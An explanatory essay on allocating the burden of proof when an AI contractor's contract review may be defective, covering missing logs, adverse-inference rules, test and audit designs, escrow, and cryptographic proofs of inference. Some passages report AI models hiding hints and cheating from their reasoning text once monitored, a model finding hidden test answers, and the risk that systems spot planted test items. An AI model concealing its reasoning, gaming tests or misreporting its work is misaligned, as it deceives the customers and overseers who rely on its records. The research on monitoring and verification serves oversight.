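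Adjudicators also know how a forecast turned out, which can make the outcome look more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias also affected the judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind*. An expert who assesses the forecasts should therefore see only the information available when the system made them, and should not know which suppliers failed.

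## Deciding what a missing or withheld record proves

An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that missing or withheld evidence would have hurt the party responsible for it. Suppose the AI contractor told the customer that its system had read every contract twice. The customer asks for the logs, and the contractor produces them for 3,100 contracts but has none for the other 900.

The adjudicator must answer five questions in order: whether anybody had a duty to keep the missing logs, who controlled them, why they are missing, what they would have shown, and how much to infer from their absence. An early answer can settle the matter. For example, if the customer ran the system on its own computers and stored the logs itself, their absence cannot count against the contractor, whatever they contained.

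### The records an AI job can leave

| Record | What it could show about the contract review |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the customer supplied all 4,000 contracts, and whether the scans were legible |
| Outputs | Which contracts the system flagged, and how it scored the others |
| Tool calls (the system's requests to other software, for example to open a file) | Whether each file opened, and how many times |
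| Model version and settings | Which system did the work, and whether the contractor had tested that version |
| Reasoning text | What the system wrote while working towards its answers |

Ordinary software usually records tool calls as it carries them out, so the AI model does not choose what appears in that log. The model does write its own reasoning text, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so a long, detailed explanation is not evidence that the explanation is honest.

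A model's reasoning text can reveal misconduct. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one AI model to check another for cheating on programming tasks. The first model caught far more cheating when it could read the second model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and answers. But when the researchers trained the second model to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

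These models are no longer among the newest, and current ones may have different rates. The results suggest treating reasoning text much as courts treat what a person says about their own conduct. If the system wrote that it would skip the remaining files to save time, that is good evidence against the AI contractor, but a statement that it had checked every file carefully is weak evidence in the contractor's favour, and the tool calls are a better guide. The critical AI reviews that the research agents received in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are also better evidence than reasoning text, because they were separate documents and nobody has to trust an agent's account of its own thinking.

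### Whether anybody had to keep the record

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* lists the main high-risk areas, including employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Under articles 12, 19 and 26, these systems must be able to record events automatically, and the firms that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

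A system that ranks job applicants would have to keep logs under these rules, but the contract review system in the example almost certainly would not, because it helps a company prepare for a sale. Even a high-risk system's logs might not settle a dispute about quality. The Act requires logs mainly so that firms and regulators can spot risks and monitor the system, and six months may pass before a customer notices an error.

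In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic information. The Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that the rule relies on an older duty to preserve evidence once a lawsuit has begun or is reasonably foreseeable, and creates no new duty. A record-keeping requirement in another law or a company's own policy does not automatically count as a duty owed in the lawsuit, but a party that knowingly ignored one may look as if it meant to lose the records.

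Suppose the AI contractor deletes all its logs 30 days after each job, and the supplier leaves in the fourth month. Rule 37(e) does not help the customer unless the contractor had reason to expect a dispute before it deleted the logs. A contractor could choose a 30-day limit to avoid the rule. A legislator who wants to rely on adverse inferences must therefore first require contractors to keep records for longer than customers usually take to find errors.

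### Who controlled the record and why it is missing

A party can be responsible for records that somebody else stores. Under American case law, a party controls records if it has a contractual right to obtain them, and courts have penalised parties that stopped paying a storage company, which then deleted their data. *Rule 37(e)* also describes a company that went through bankruptcy during a lawsuit. One successor kept the lawsuit, while the other took the documents and later destroyed many of them in a computer upgrade. The court held the first successor responsible, partly because it had helped arrange the split. A court would probably also hold an AI contractor responsible if it moved its logs to a sister company that then lost them.

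An AI contractor often rents its model from a developer that shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the contractor has no right to the full text, its failure to produce that text is not evidence that the review was good or bad. If the AI system were itself the contractor, it might control none of its own records.

The reason a record is missing affects what an adjudicator can learn from its absence. Suppose that out of 1,000 contract reviews, 200 are bad (they find less than 95% of the clauses) and 800 are good. If logs are missing for 40% of the bad reviews and 10% of the good ones, that makes 80 of each. A review with missing logs therefore has a 50% chance of being bad, compared with 20% for all reviews. The table compares this case with two in which the adjudicator knows why the logs are missing.

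| Why the logs are missing | Share of bad reviews | Share of good reviews | Chance that a review with missing logs is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor deletes all logs after 30 days | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Nobody knows | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| The contractor deleted them after a complaint | 20% | 1% | 83% |

If a contractor deletes everything on a schedule, missing logs are no evidence about quality. If the customer controlled the logs, their absence may favour the contractor. For example, if customers lose the logs of 10% of bad reviews and 40% of good ones, because some want to hide that the work was sound, the chance that a review with missing logs is bad falls from about 20% to about 6%.

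A 50% chance falls just short of the preponderance standard, so a customer with the burden of persuasion would still lose. Suppose events also bring to light one relevant contract, which the review missed. If bad reviews miss such a contract 10% of the time and good reviews 4% of the time, the miss alone raises the chance of a bad review from 20% to 38%, which is also too low for the customer to win. The miss and the missing logs together raise it to 71%, which is enough, provided that the two have no common cause apart from the quality of the review.

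These rates would also change once contractors knew that missing logs were treated as evidence of bad work. Good contractors would take more care to keep their logs. If only 1% of good reviews then had missing logs, and the share for bad reviews stayed at 40%, a missing log would mean a 91% chance of bad work. However, contractors that do bad work could also keep complete logs if the logs did not reveal the problem, and a missing log would then be much weaker evidence of bad work.

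### How far the inference should go

A court's harshest response to missing evidence is to decide the case against the party responsible. Rule 37(e) allows this only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the information. The same condition applies if the court presumes that the information was unfavourable, or tells the jury that it may or must do so. In *Thomas Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc., et al*, the US District Court for the District of Maryland noted that even gross negligence is not enough. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*, says the 2015 rule was meant to create a single national standard. Several federal appeals courts had previously allowed adverse inferences when evidence was lost through carelessness, and they can still do so for physical evidence.

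Even without finding intent, a court may order whatever is needed to cure the harm to one side from lost information, if the other side failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and nobody can restore or replace it. The court could let the customer tell the jury about the missing logs, or stop the AI contractor from arguing that the system read the 900 contracts twice. Rule 37(e) leaves open who has to prove the harm, which can decide the matter because nobody can show what was in a log that no longer exists.

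According to National Law Review's *Rule 37 in Action* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated harm and intent as separate questions in *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*. The plaintiff, who had sued her former employer, deleted text messages with co-workers, and the court upheld the dismissal of her case. A customer that destroyed its own emails about how useful the contract review was would run the same risk.

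English judges have more freedom. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had never measured the noise on its ships, as it should have, and a former employee had lost some of his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically. This approach suits a case in which an AI contractor should have kept logs but never turned logging on.

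A party's failure to produce evidence does not always count against it, though. In the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), a postman alleged that the company had rejected his job applications because of his race. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* explains that Royal Mail called two managers who knew its recruitment process in general, but none of the people who had made the decisions. The postman wanted the employment tribunal to infer that those people knew his race and had chosen candidates of a different race. The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. It held that tribunals should use common sense in deciding whether to draw such inferences, considering factors such as whether the witness was available, what they could probably have said, and what other evidence there was.

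German medical law is more predictable. Under section 630h(3) of the Civil Code, if a doctor does not record a medically essential measure or does not keep the patient's file, the court presumes that the doctor did not take the measure. The patient does not have to show that the doctor meant to hide anything, and the doctor can rebut the presumption. Altmeyers Encyclopedia's *Patient rights act* notes that the court does not automatically presume that the omission harmed the patient.

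In the contract review case, the German approach would lead the adjudicator to presume that the system had not read the 900 contracts twice. That would help the customer prove that the contractor's statement was false, but it would not prove that the review found less than 95% of the clauses. Suppose the 200 relevant contracts are spread evenly, so that 45 are among the 900. If the system misses 10% of clauses when it reads a contract once and 3% when it reads it twice, it will miss about nine in all, within the ten that the promise allows.

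Under a separate rule in section 630h(1), the court presumes an error if a patient is harmed by a general risk that the doctor could fully control, such as faulty equipment. An unpredictable reaction in the patient's body does not qualify. Kvirkvia's *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Medical Liability* treats this kind of risk as a ground for reversing the burden of proof. For AI work, a similar presumption might apply if the contractor's software failed to open an intact file, but not if the system misread an ambiguous clause. The presumption depends on who controlled the risk, so a bad outcome alone does not trigger it. Rütz (2017) notes that the German legislature was largely writing down decades of case law and deliberately decided against a general reversal of the burden in medical cases.

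Under the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), claimants normally have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, article 9 lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the defendant fails to do so, article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must presume the same if the claimant shows that the harm came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use, or that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm.

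Article 10 also covers cases in which the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after the defendant discloses its evidence, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, argues that they add a new kind of strictness to a law that also requires no proof of fault and limits the available defences.

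| Rule | What triggers it | Does intent matter? | Effect if the same rule applied to the logs of the 900 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 37(e) | A party loses electronic information after it should have expected a lawsuit | Yes, for the severest measures | The court may presume that the logs were unfavourable |
| English case law | A party leaves a gap that it could have been expected to fill | It affects the weight | The court may infer that there was no second reading, but need not |
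| German section 630h(3) | A doctor does not record an essential measure or keep the file | No | The court presumes that there was no second reading |
| EU directive, article 10(2)(a) | A defendant does not disclose relevant evidence that it has | No | The court presumes that the whole product was defective |

For AI work, the German approach seems the best starting point, because the adjudicator presumes only the fact that a missing record should have shown. Presuming that the whole review was bad would let a customer recover $20,000 because of a few lost files. That wider presumption makes more sense if the contractor has the logs and refuses to hand them over, since the contractor can avoid the consequences by producing them.

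The threat of an inference alone cannot deter a contractor from deleting a log that would certainly prove its work bad. If the contractor keeps the log, it has to refund $20,000. If it deletes the log, the adjudicator can use an inference to order at most the same refund, and might not draw the inference at all. To deter deletion, the law has to add a penalty, such as a fine or the other side's legal costs, or require the contractor to send the log to an independent firm before anybody knows how good the work was.

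### Which European rules reach poor work

The EU directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by the same date. Five days before that deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft law, though the responsible department expected to be on time.

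The directive treats AI systems as products, even when customers use them over the internet, but it does not cover purely financial loss from poor work. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they do not use for work. The directive defines a defective product as an unsafe one, so a contract review that misses clauses is unfit for its purpose but not defective. The directive also excludes information and services as such. Rimkutė notes that this exclusion preserves an earlier ruling by the EU's highest court, which held that wrong information in a newspaper does not make the newspaper defective.

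The customer in the example is a company that lost money by relying on a report, so it could not use the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand will similarly be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses from its AI agent.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second EU law that would have gone further, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it did not expect governments to agree, and its *Withdrawal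 of Commission Proposals* (2025) made this official in October. The directive covered only claims outside contract, so it would not have helped much with a dispute over a fee.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The same month in Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report in late 2027 (*Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

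Italy already has a rule that could apply to the contract review. Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, covers claims for damages caused by using an AI system, contractual or not. Mondaq reports that once the claimant has presented evidence making the claim plausible, a court can order the other party or a third party to disclose system logs and technical documents. If a party refuses without good reason to disclose certain documents required by the AI Act, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. For other evidence, it may draw inferences from the refusal.

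An Italian customer with one missed contract and a lost supplier might have enough evidence to obtain the logs. But a third party that refuses to hand them over faces a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000, which a large AI developer might willingly pay to keep its system's reasoning text secret.

### Running the job again

An AI contractor that has lost its logs may offer to run the system again on the same contracts. This offer matters because Rule 37(e) bars a court from ordering any of the measures described above if further discovery can restore or replace the lost information.

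A rerun cannot show what happened the first time. If a new run reads the 900 contracts twice, that does not prove the original run did. The new run may not even reproduce the original list, because the developer may have withdrawn the model, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. This can happen because the way a server groups requests from different users can slightly alter its calculations. The company removed the variation by changing the software, but an ordinary customer cannot assume that a provider has done the same.

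A rerun is more useful as a cheap way to look for misses. In the example, another run costs $1,500. Suppose it flags 25 contracts that the original review did not, and a lawyer reads them for $625 and finds the clause in 12. Adding the miss already known makes 13. If the original review correctly flagged 190 contracts, it found at most 190 out of 203, or 93.6%, and the customer has proved its case for $2,125. The rerun can use a newer model because the lawyer checks every contract it flags.

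If the rerun finds nothing new, that is only weak evidence for the contractor. The contractor could also run the system ten times and show the adjudicator only the run that best matches the original, so the adjudicator should ask for the results of every run or have somebody independent do the rerun.

### How record rules go wrong

Once adjudicators decide cases on records, contractors have a reason to produce records that look good. A contractor could instruct its system to end each file with a note saying it checked the contract carefully. Such a note takes almost no effort to produce, so it proves almost nothing. Contractors could also train their systems to keep doubts out of their reasoning text, but the OpenAI experiment suggests this would hide bad conduct without stopping it. An adjudicator can guard against both by relying on records that ordinary software makes during the job, preferably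 with a copy held by someone other than the contractor.

A contractor can also hand over more records than the customer can realistically read. If each reading of a contract leaves five pages of logs, two readings of all 4,000 contracts leave 40,000 pages, which would take a person about 667 hours at one page a minute. The EU directive lets courts require evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. According to its recitals, a defendant may even have to create new documents by compiling what it has. Here, a table with one row per contract and the time of each reading would be enough. The adjudicator could check the table's accuracy by comparing a few rows with the full logs.

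Some of the records contain other people's confidential information, such as the suppliers' prices and employees' names in the 4,000 contracts. European data protection law does not allow firms to keep personal data longer than they need it, and the contractor may regard its instructions to the system as a trade secret. These are legitimate reasons to limit a record, but a firm could also use them as an excuse for not having one. Courts can allow redacted copies or restrict who sees the records, and both the EU directive and the Italian decree provide for this. A log could also store a code computed from each file's contents instead of the text, which would show exactly which file the system opened.

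The most serious weakness is that an inference may apply to only one side, or only to some ways of losing evidence. Article 9 of the directive lets a defendant ask for the claimant's evidence too, but the presumption in article 10 applies only when the defendant fails to disclose. If a similar rule covered the contract review, a customer that had supplied illegible scans could delete them and then blame the system for what it missed. National courts might still penalise the customer, but the contractor would have no matching presumption.

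The contractor's duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal, so a contractor that deleted a log a month before being asked for it may also avoid the presumption it would face for refusing to hand it over. A court could presume a defect if the law required the product to have a logging function and it had none, but this does not clearly cover a contractor that logged everything and then erased it.

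A fairer rule would apply to whichever party had a duty to keep the record, and would treat deleting it in breach of that duty at least as severely as refusing to disclose it. The customer would be responsible for the contracts it supplied, and the AI contractor for its logs and settings. If both had lost records they should have kept, the adjudicator could draw no useful inference against either, and the party with the burden of persuasion would lose.

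## Writing the allocation into the contract

Before the review starts, the company and the AI contractor can agree on who must prove what, or on a test that leaves little to prove, rather than accept the burden of proof that a statute or a court would give them. Agreement is easier then because neither side knows yet whether the review will be good.

### Paying for precision or for proof

Parties spend money drafting a contract and may spend more enforcing it. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, argue that parties can trade one cost against the other. For example, a buyer can order a widget that weighs ten pounds or a widget of merchantable quality. If the contract specifies the weight, a court only has to establish what the widget weighs. Requiring merchantable quality takes less drafting, but a court must decide what makes a widget merchantable and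 then whether this one was.

Precise terms for the contract review would define the clause and say how to measure the 95% and how to count ambiguous contracts and illegible scans. Suppose drafting these terms costs $2,000 and one job in twenty leads to a dispute. They are then worth having only if they save more than $40,000 per dispute. But if a contractor reuses the same terms for a hundred customers, drafting costs $20 a job, and the terms need to save only $400 per dispute. Precise terms therefore make more sense for a standard AI service than for a one-off project.

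Parties can also make disputes cheaper by choosing the rules of proof, which makes vague promises more practical. Scott and Triantis found many examples of such rules in agreements that protect company directors against legal costs if they acted in good faith. In a database of commercial contracts, 134 of these agreements raised the standard of proof to clear and convincing evidence, and 38 put the burden on the party that had to pay. Without a good-faith condition, a company would have to protect dishonest directors too. But an ordinary condition would let it refuse to pay an honest director and make her prove her good faith in court. Presuming good faith unless the company disproves it is a compromise. An AI contract could similarly promise reasonable care and presume it if the contractor produces complete logs.

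The wording of a contract can shift the burden of proof without an explicit clause about it. Scott and Triantis compare two versions of a franchise agreement. If the franchisee may transfer the business whenever that is reasonable, a franchisor that objects must prove that the transfer was unreasonable. If the franchisee needs the franchisor's consent, which the franchisor may not unreasonably withhold, the franchisee must prove that the refusal was unreasonable. In the example, "the fee is due if the review finds 95% of the clauses" would suggest that the contractor must prove the review met that target, while "the customer may recover the fee if the review finds less" would leave the customer to prove that it fell short.

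The order of payment also matters because it often determines who has to sue. Scott and Triantis discuss a buyer that accepted a shipment of chicken and then sued because the birds were a lower grade than it wanted. The court could not tell which grade the contract required, so the buyer lost. In another case, a buyer refused cotton from a ship called *Peerless* because two ships had that name. The seller sued and lost because it could not prove which ship the contract referred to. A customer that pays an AI contractor in advance is in the same position as the chicken buyer. Paying afterwards helps, though a customer that has accepted the work may still have the burden of proof under the statutory rules described earlier.

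Putting the burden on the contractor can discourage good work if proof is expensive. In Scott and Triantis's example, a job costs an agent $100, and she owes $105 if she does not do it. If the other side has the burden, it will not sue an agent who did the job, so she saves $5 by doing it. If she has the burden and proof costs $10, doing the job and proving it would cost her $110, and she would rather pay $105. In the contract review, careful work costs an extra $1,500 and the refund is $20,000, so a contractor with the burden still gains by working carefully if it can prove its case for less than $18,500. It can do that with a $3,000 check of its records, but not with a $100,000 re-review.

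Scott and Triantis think the best allocation depends so much on the circumstances that the law can only provide defaults. They accept that some parties use these clauses to gain an unfair advantage.

### Vague promises and imperfect measures

Vague terms also expose the parties to a court's mistakes. Gennaioli's *Optimal Contracts with Enforcement Risk* models judges who may be biased and see only an imperfect signal of what happened. To protect whichever side is more vulnerable to error, the parties write simple contracts in which payment does not depend on the disputed facts. A fixed fee with no refund would protect an AI contractor in this way, but would give the customer no remedy for careless work.

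Gennaioli and Ponzetto's *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* (2017) finds that vague terms can be worth the risk. In the model, only the agent can see their own effort, and every measure of the result is imperfect. Unfavourable evidence proves that the work was bad, but favourable evidence can appear even when the work was bad. Courts always use measures that earlier cases have established. Each side can also look for new evidence, which a biased judge may ignore.

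The best contract in the model pays the agent only if the established measures are favourable, the agent produces new favourable evidence, and the court accepts no evidence of bad work. Some good work then goes unpaid, so the contract sets a higher price to compensate. If every judge favours customers, judges would ignore any new evidence of good work, so the best contract moves the burden to the customer and pays the agent unless the customer proves a fault. This contract can also be best when the bias is less extreme, if the parties cannot raise the price far enough.

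Two of the model's assumptions limit what this implies for AI work: litigation costs nothing, and the parties can hide evidence but not fake it. In a dispute over a $20,000 review, litigation would probably be expensive relative to the amount at stake. A single missed clause also does not prove that the work was bad, unlike an unfavourable signal in the model. The argument for vague terms therefore seems stronger for a large advisory project, where the parties could afford a hearing and would struggle to define good work in advance.

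Litigation over vague terms can benefit later parties. Gennaioli and Ponzetto describe a case in which a brewer had promised its best efforts to sell another company's beer. The court compared the brewer's sales with those of similar brewers, and later courts and contracts adopted the same comparison. There is little precedent of this kind for AI work, and confidential arbitration would not create much.

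### Planted contracts

Suppose the customer mixes into the batch 60 extra contracts that it knows contain the clause, and the review passes if it misses the clause in at most eight of them. If each planted clause has the same independent chance of being missed, the results are as follows.

| Share of clauses the system misses | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
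| 10% | 86% | 14% |
| 15% | 44% | 56% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The test almost never fails a system that misses 5% of the clauses or passes one that misses 30%. But it usually passes a system that misses 10%, twice what the contract allows. Telling 5% from 10% with about a 5% chance of error each way would take around 300 planted contracts and a maximum of 21 misses to pass.

The customer has to prepare the test. Only one in twenty of its own contracts has the clause, so finding 60 would mean reading about 1,200, at a cost of $30,000. A lawyer could instead add the clause to 60 old contracts from other deals, perhaps for $1,500. If the parties then define the promised result as passing the test, nobody has to prove afterwards what share of the clauses the review found. If a pass only creates a presumption that the review was good, the customer can still try to prove that it was bad.

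The test fails if the contractor can recognise the planted contracts, because it could run its system over those 60 again for about $23 and be careless with the rest. A system that normally misses 30% of the clauses has a 0.2% chance of passing, but this rises to 43% if it recognises half the planted contracts and gets all of those right. Unfamiliar supplier names or identical wording in all 60 could reveal which contracts are planted. The contractor may not intend to cheat, since AI systems sometimes find hidden answers by themselves, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

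A dishonest customer could plant illegible scans or clauses that lawyers would disagree about. An independent lawyer should therefore prepare the contracts and deposit the answers before the review begins. The lawyer should also plant some contracts without the clause, because otherwise a system that flagged every contract would pass.

### Random audits

A contractor cannot give audited contracts special treatment if an expert chooses them after delivery. Suppose a lawyer both parties agree on reads 600 random contracts that the review did not flag, and the review fails if at least five contain the clause. With 200 relevant contracts in the batch, this audit wrongly fails about 1% of reviews that miss 5% of the clauses and wrongly passes about 3% of those that miss 30%. It is roughly as accurate as the planted test but costs $15,000, because most of the contracts the lawyer reads do not contain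 the clause.

A $15,000 audit is too expensive for every $20,000 job, but the parties can audit only some jobs. Suppose they audit one randomly chosen job in ten, and the contractor must refund the fee if the job fails. A contractor that misses 30% of the clauses then loses, on average, about $1,900 more per job than one that misses 5%. Careful work costs an extra $1,500 per job, so the contractor saves money by doing it. The audits also cost an average of $1,500 per job. If the parties audited one job in twenty, they would need a larger penalty to make careful work worthwhile for the contractor.

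In an audited job, only a side that wants to challenge the expert's finding has to bring evidence. Scott and Triantis describe a similar arrangement in building contracts, where the owner makes the final payment once an architect certifies the work. The certificate usually creates a presumption that the builder performed, which the owner can rebut by proving fraud, bias or mistake. The arrangement can still go wrong, as in a well-known New York case where the architect refused to certify a house over an apparently trivial defect and the court held that the builder could be paid anyway.

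Scott and Triantis expect an architect to be fair in order to get work from both builders and owners. An expert who audits AI reviews may care more about pleasing contractors, because a contractor needs audits regularly and a customer may buy only one review. The contractor therefore should not choose the expert alone, and neither side should control the lottery. If the customer could choose when to audit, it could threaten an audit to get a discount. If the contractor could predict which jobs the lottery would select, it would need to be careful only with those.

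### Escrow and bonds

With *escrow*, a bank or other third party holds the fee until the parties meet agreed conditions. Suppose a bank holds the $20,000 after the AI contractor delivers the review. If the customer does not object within the challenge period, the bank pays the contractor. To object, the customer must deposit a $5,000 bond, and an expert both parties have agreed on then checks the review. If the review is defective, the customer gets the fee and bond back, and the contractor pays for the check. If the review is sound, the contractor gets the fee and the customer loses the bond, which pays for the check and compensates the contractor for the delay.

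If the check is accurate and p is the chance that the review is defective, the customer gains on average by objecting if

p × $20,000 > (1 − p) × $5,000

which means that p must be more than 20%. In general, the threshold is the bond divided by the sum of the bond and the refund. A customer that knows only that one review in five is defective therefore has nothing to gain. Now suppose a supplier leaves and the review turns out to have missed its contract, which raised the chance of a defect to 38% in an earlier calculation. The customer should object, with an expected gain of about $4,500.

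The bond has to be large enough to pay for the check. A $5,000 bond is enough if the expert can use the contractor's records and complete the check for $3,000. A $15,000 check needs a bond of at least $15,000, which raises the threshold to 43%. For the full $100,000 re-review, the threshold would be 83%, and few customers could risk that much money anyway.

An inaccurate check undermines the arrangement. If the expert wrongly condemns more than 20% of good reviews, a customer gains on average by objecting to work it knows is sound. METR's study of software maintainers suggests this is a realistic worry for some kinds of work. The parties could use a larger bond or, as METR did, give the expert some work known to be good.

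Under this arrangement, the customer must object first and risk money, but the expert produces the evidence. The parties still need to decide who gets the fee if the expert cannot reach a conclusion, because that choice sets the burden of persuasion. The contractor can also profit from faults that stay hidden during the challenge period. In the example, the supplier might leave in the fourth month, after a 30-day period had ended. A longer period would protect the customer but make an honest contractor wait for its money, and the customer could threaten further delay to demand a discount.

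The bond should also stay close to what a failed challenge costs the contractor. Gennaioli and Ponzetto note that American courts treat unreasonably large agreed damages as penalties and so refuse to enforce them. A court might treat a customer's bond the same way if the contractor could keep far more than it had lost.

### Results accepted unless challenged

People who pay others to run computer programs face a similar problem, because they cannot see whether the provider ran the program they paid for. For example, an AI provider might save money by using a smaller model. Some systems accept a result unless somebody challenges it, while others accept it only with a mathematical proof.

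*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the first approach to AI models. The model's owner publishes digital fingerprints of its weights and structure. The provider runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the provider gets paid. A challenger has to run the model again and show that the two results differ by more than an agreed tolerance, which allows for small rounding differences between chips.

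The provider then divides the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part where the results disagree. They repeat this until a single operation remains, such as one matrix multiplication. Calculating the largest possible rounding error may then settle the dispute. Otherwise a small committee votes, using tighter limits based on tests of real chips. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, so neither can win by stalling.

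This adds only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In tests by Yao and colleagues, attacks designed to stay within the tolerances never succeeded under the tighter limits, but up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B when only the theoretical limits applied. The system is a prototype for models whose weights are public. It needs a committee with an honest majority and challengers with hardware comparable to the provider's. If no customer runs the model again, a provider can substitute a cheaper one without being caught.

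### Results accepted only with a proof

With a cryptographic proof, the provider has to produce evidence every time. The proof is a file that anyone can check against the model's fingerprint without rerunning the model. Faking one would require breaking the cryptography.

These proofs were slow in 2025. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that took about 22 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a run of the larger Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes a much faster method, in which the provider reveals only some of the values the model computed. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker because the provider may have cheated in the values it didn't reveal.

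Full proofs for much larger models arrived in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one chip. A proof takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Anthropic warns that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

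The same month, Solberg (2026) described Sable, a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai. It proves every token of a reply and shows that the provider did not cut the reply short. Solberg notes that a shortened reply would still pass FlashProve's default check, which covers one token per proof. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, takes Sable 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

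At that price, the contractor could prove that the AI system read every contract twice. If each contract fits in 4,096 tokens, proving 8,000 readings would cost about $512 and take one chip about nine days. The proofs would fill more than a terabyte. But the contractor would have to use an open model, because Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights. About 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them, so a contractor with a secret model could expose it during the third such review.

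It would also have to use a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers. On one test, this version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's only 86.3% of the time. FlashProve hides the weights, but the computing could be too expensive for a larger system. If the $1,500 spent on running the contractor's system all went to computing, a proof at 72 times that amount would cost $108,000, more than a re-review by lawyers.

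Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular text. If the model read a contract and missed the clause, the proof would be valid and the answer would still be wrong. The proof also does not show whether the contractor turned the scan into text correctly or gave the model sensible instructions. UA.News gives the example of a company proving that an AI model approved its business plan. An investor would learn which model approved the plan, but not whether the plan was good.

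Proofs and challenges of this kind therefore suit disputes over which model the contractor used and what it read. The parties still need planted contracts, an audit or a lawyer's judgement for disputes over whether the review met its target.

### Legal limits on burden clauses

A contractor that writes its own standard terms could use these tools against its customers, for example by combining a ten-day challenge period with a large bond. The law restricts such terms mainly in consumer contracts.

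The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 covers terms that a consumer did not individually negotiate. Its annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that unduly restrict the consumer's evidence or make the consumer prove what the law requires the other party to prove. The list is only indicative, so a court must still decide whether the term creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. If it does, the term does not bind the consumer. A service that reviewed leases for tenants would have trouble enforcing a clause that made tenants prove every error. A large bond might also be unfair, because the annex covers terms that make it harder for consumers to take legal action.

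German law is stricter. Section 309 no. 12 of the Civil Code invalidates any standard term that changes the burden of proof to the other party's disadvantage. This expressly covers terms that make the customer prove facts within the supplier's area of responsibility, such as what happened inside an AI system, and terms in which the customer confirms certain facts, such as having tested the output and found it accurate. A separately signed receipt is still valid.

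Businesses have more freedom to assign the burden of proof by contract. Section 309 does not apply directly when the customer is a business, but German courts often use it as a guide and can still strike down standard terms that put a business at an unreasonable disadvantage. These controls do not apply to terms the parties genuinely negotiated, though a supplier has to show that it was willing to change them. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 treats a restriction on the rules of evidence much like an exclusion of liability, so a supplier's standard term may have to pass the Act's reasonableness test. The indemnity agreements that Scott and Triantis collected suggest that American businesses often agree on clauses that assign the burden of proof.

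The company in the example could therefore negotiate most of these arrangements with its AI contractor. A clause requiring the customer to prove the state of the scans it supplied and the contractor to prove what its logs recorded would be easier to defend than one that put the whole burden of proof on the customer.
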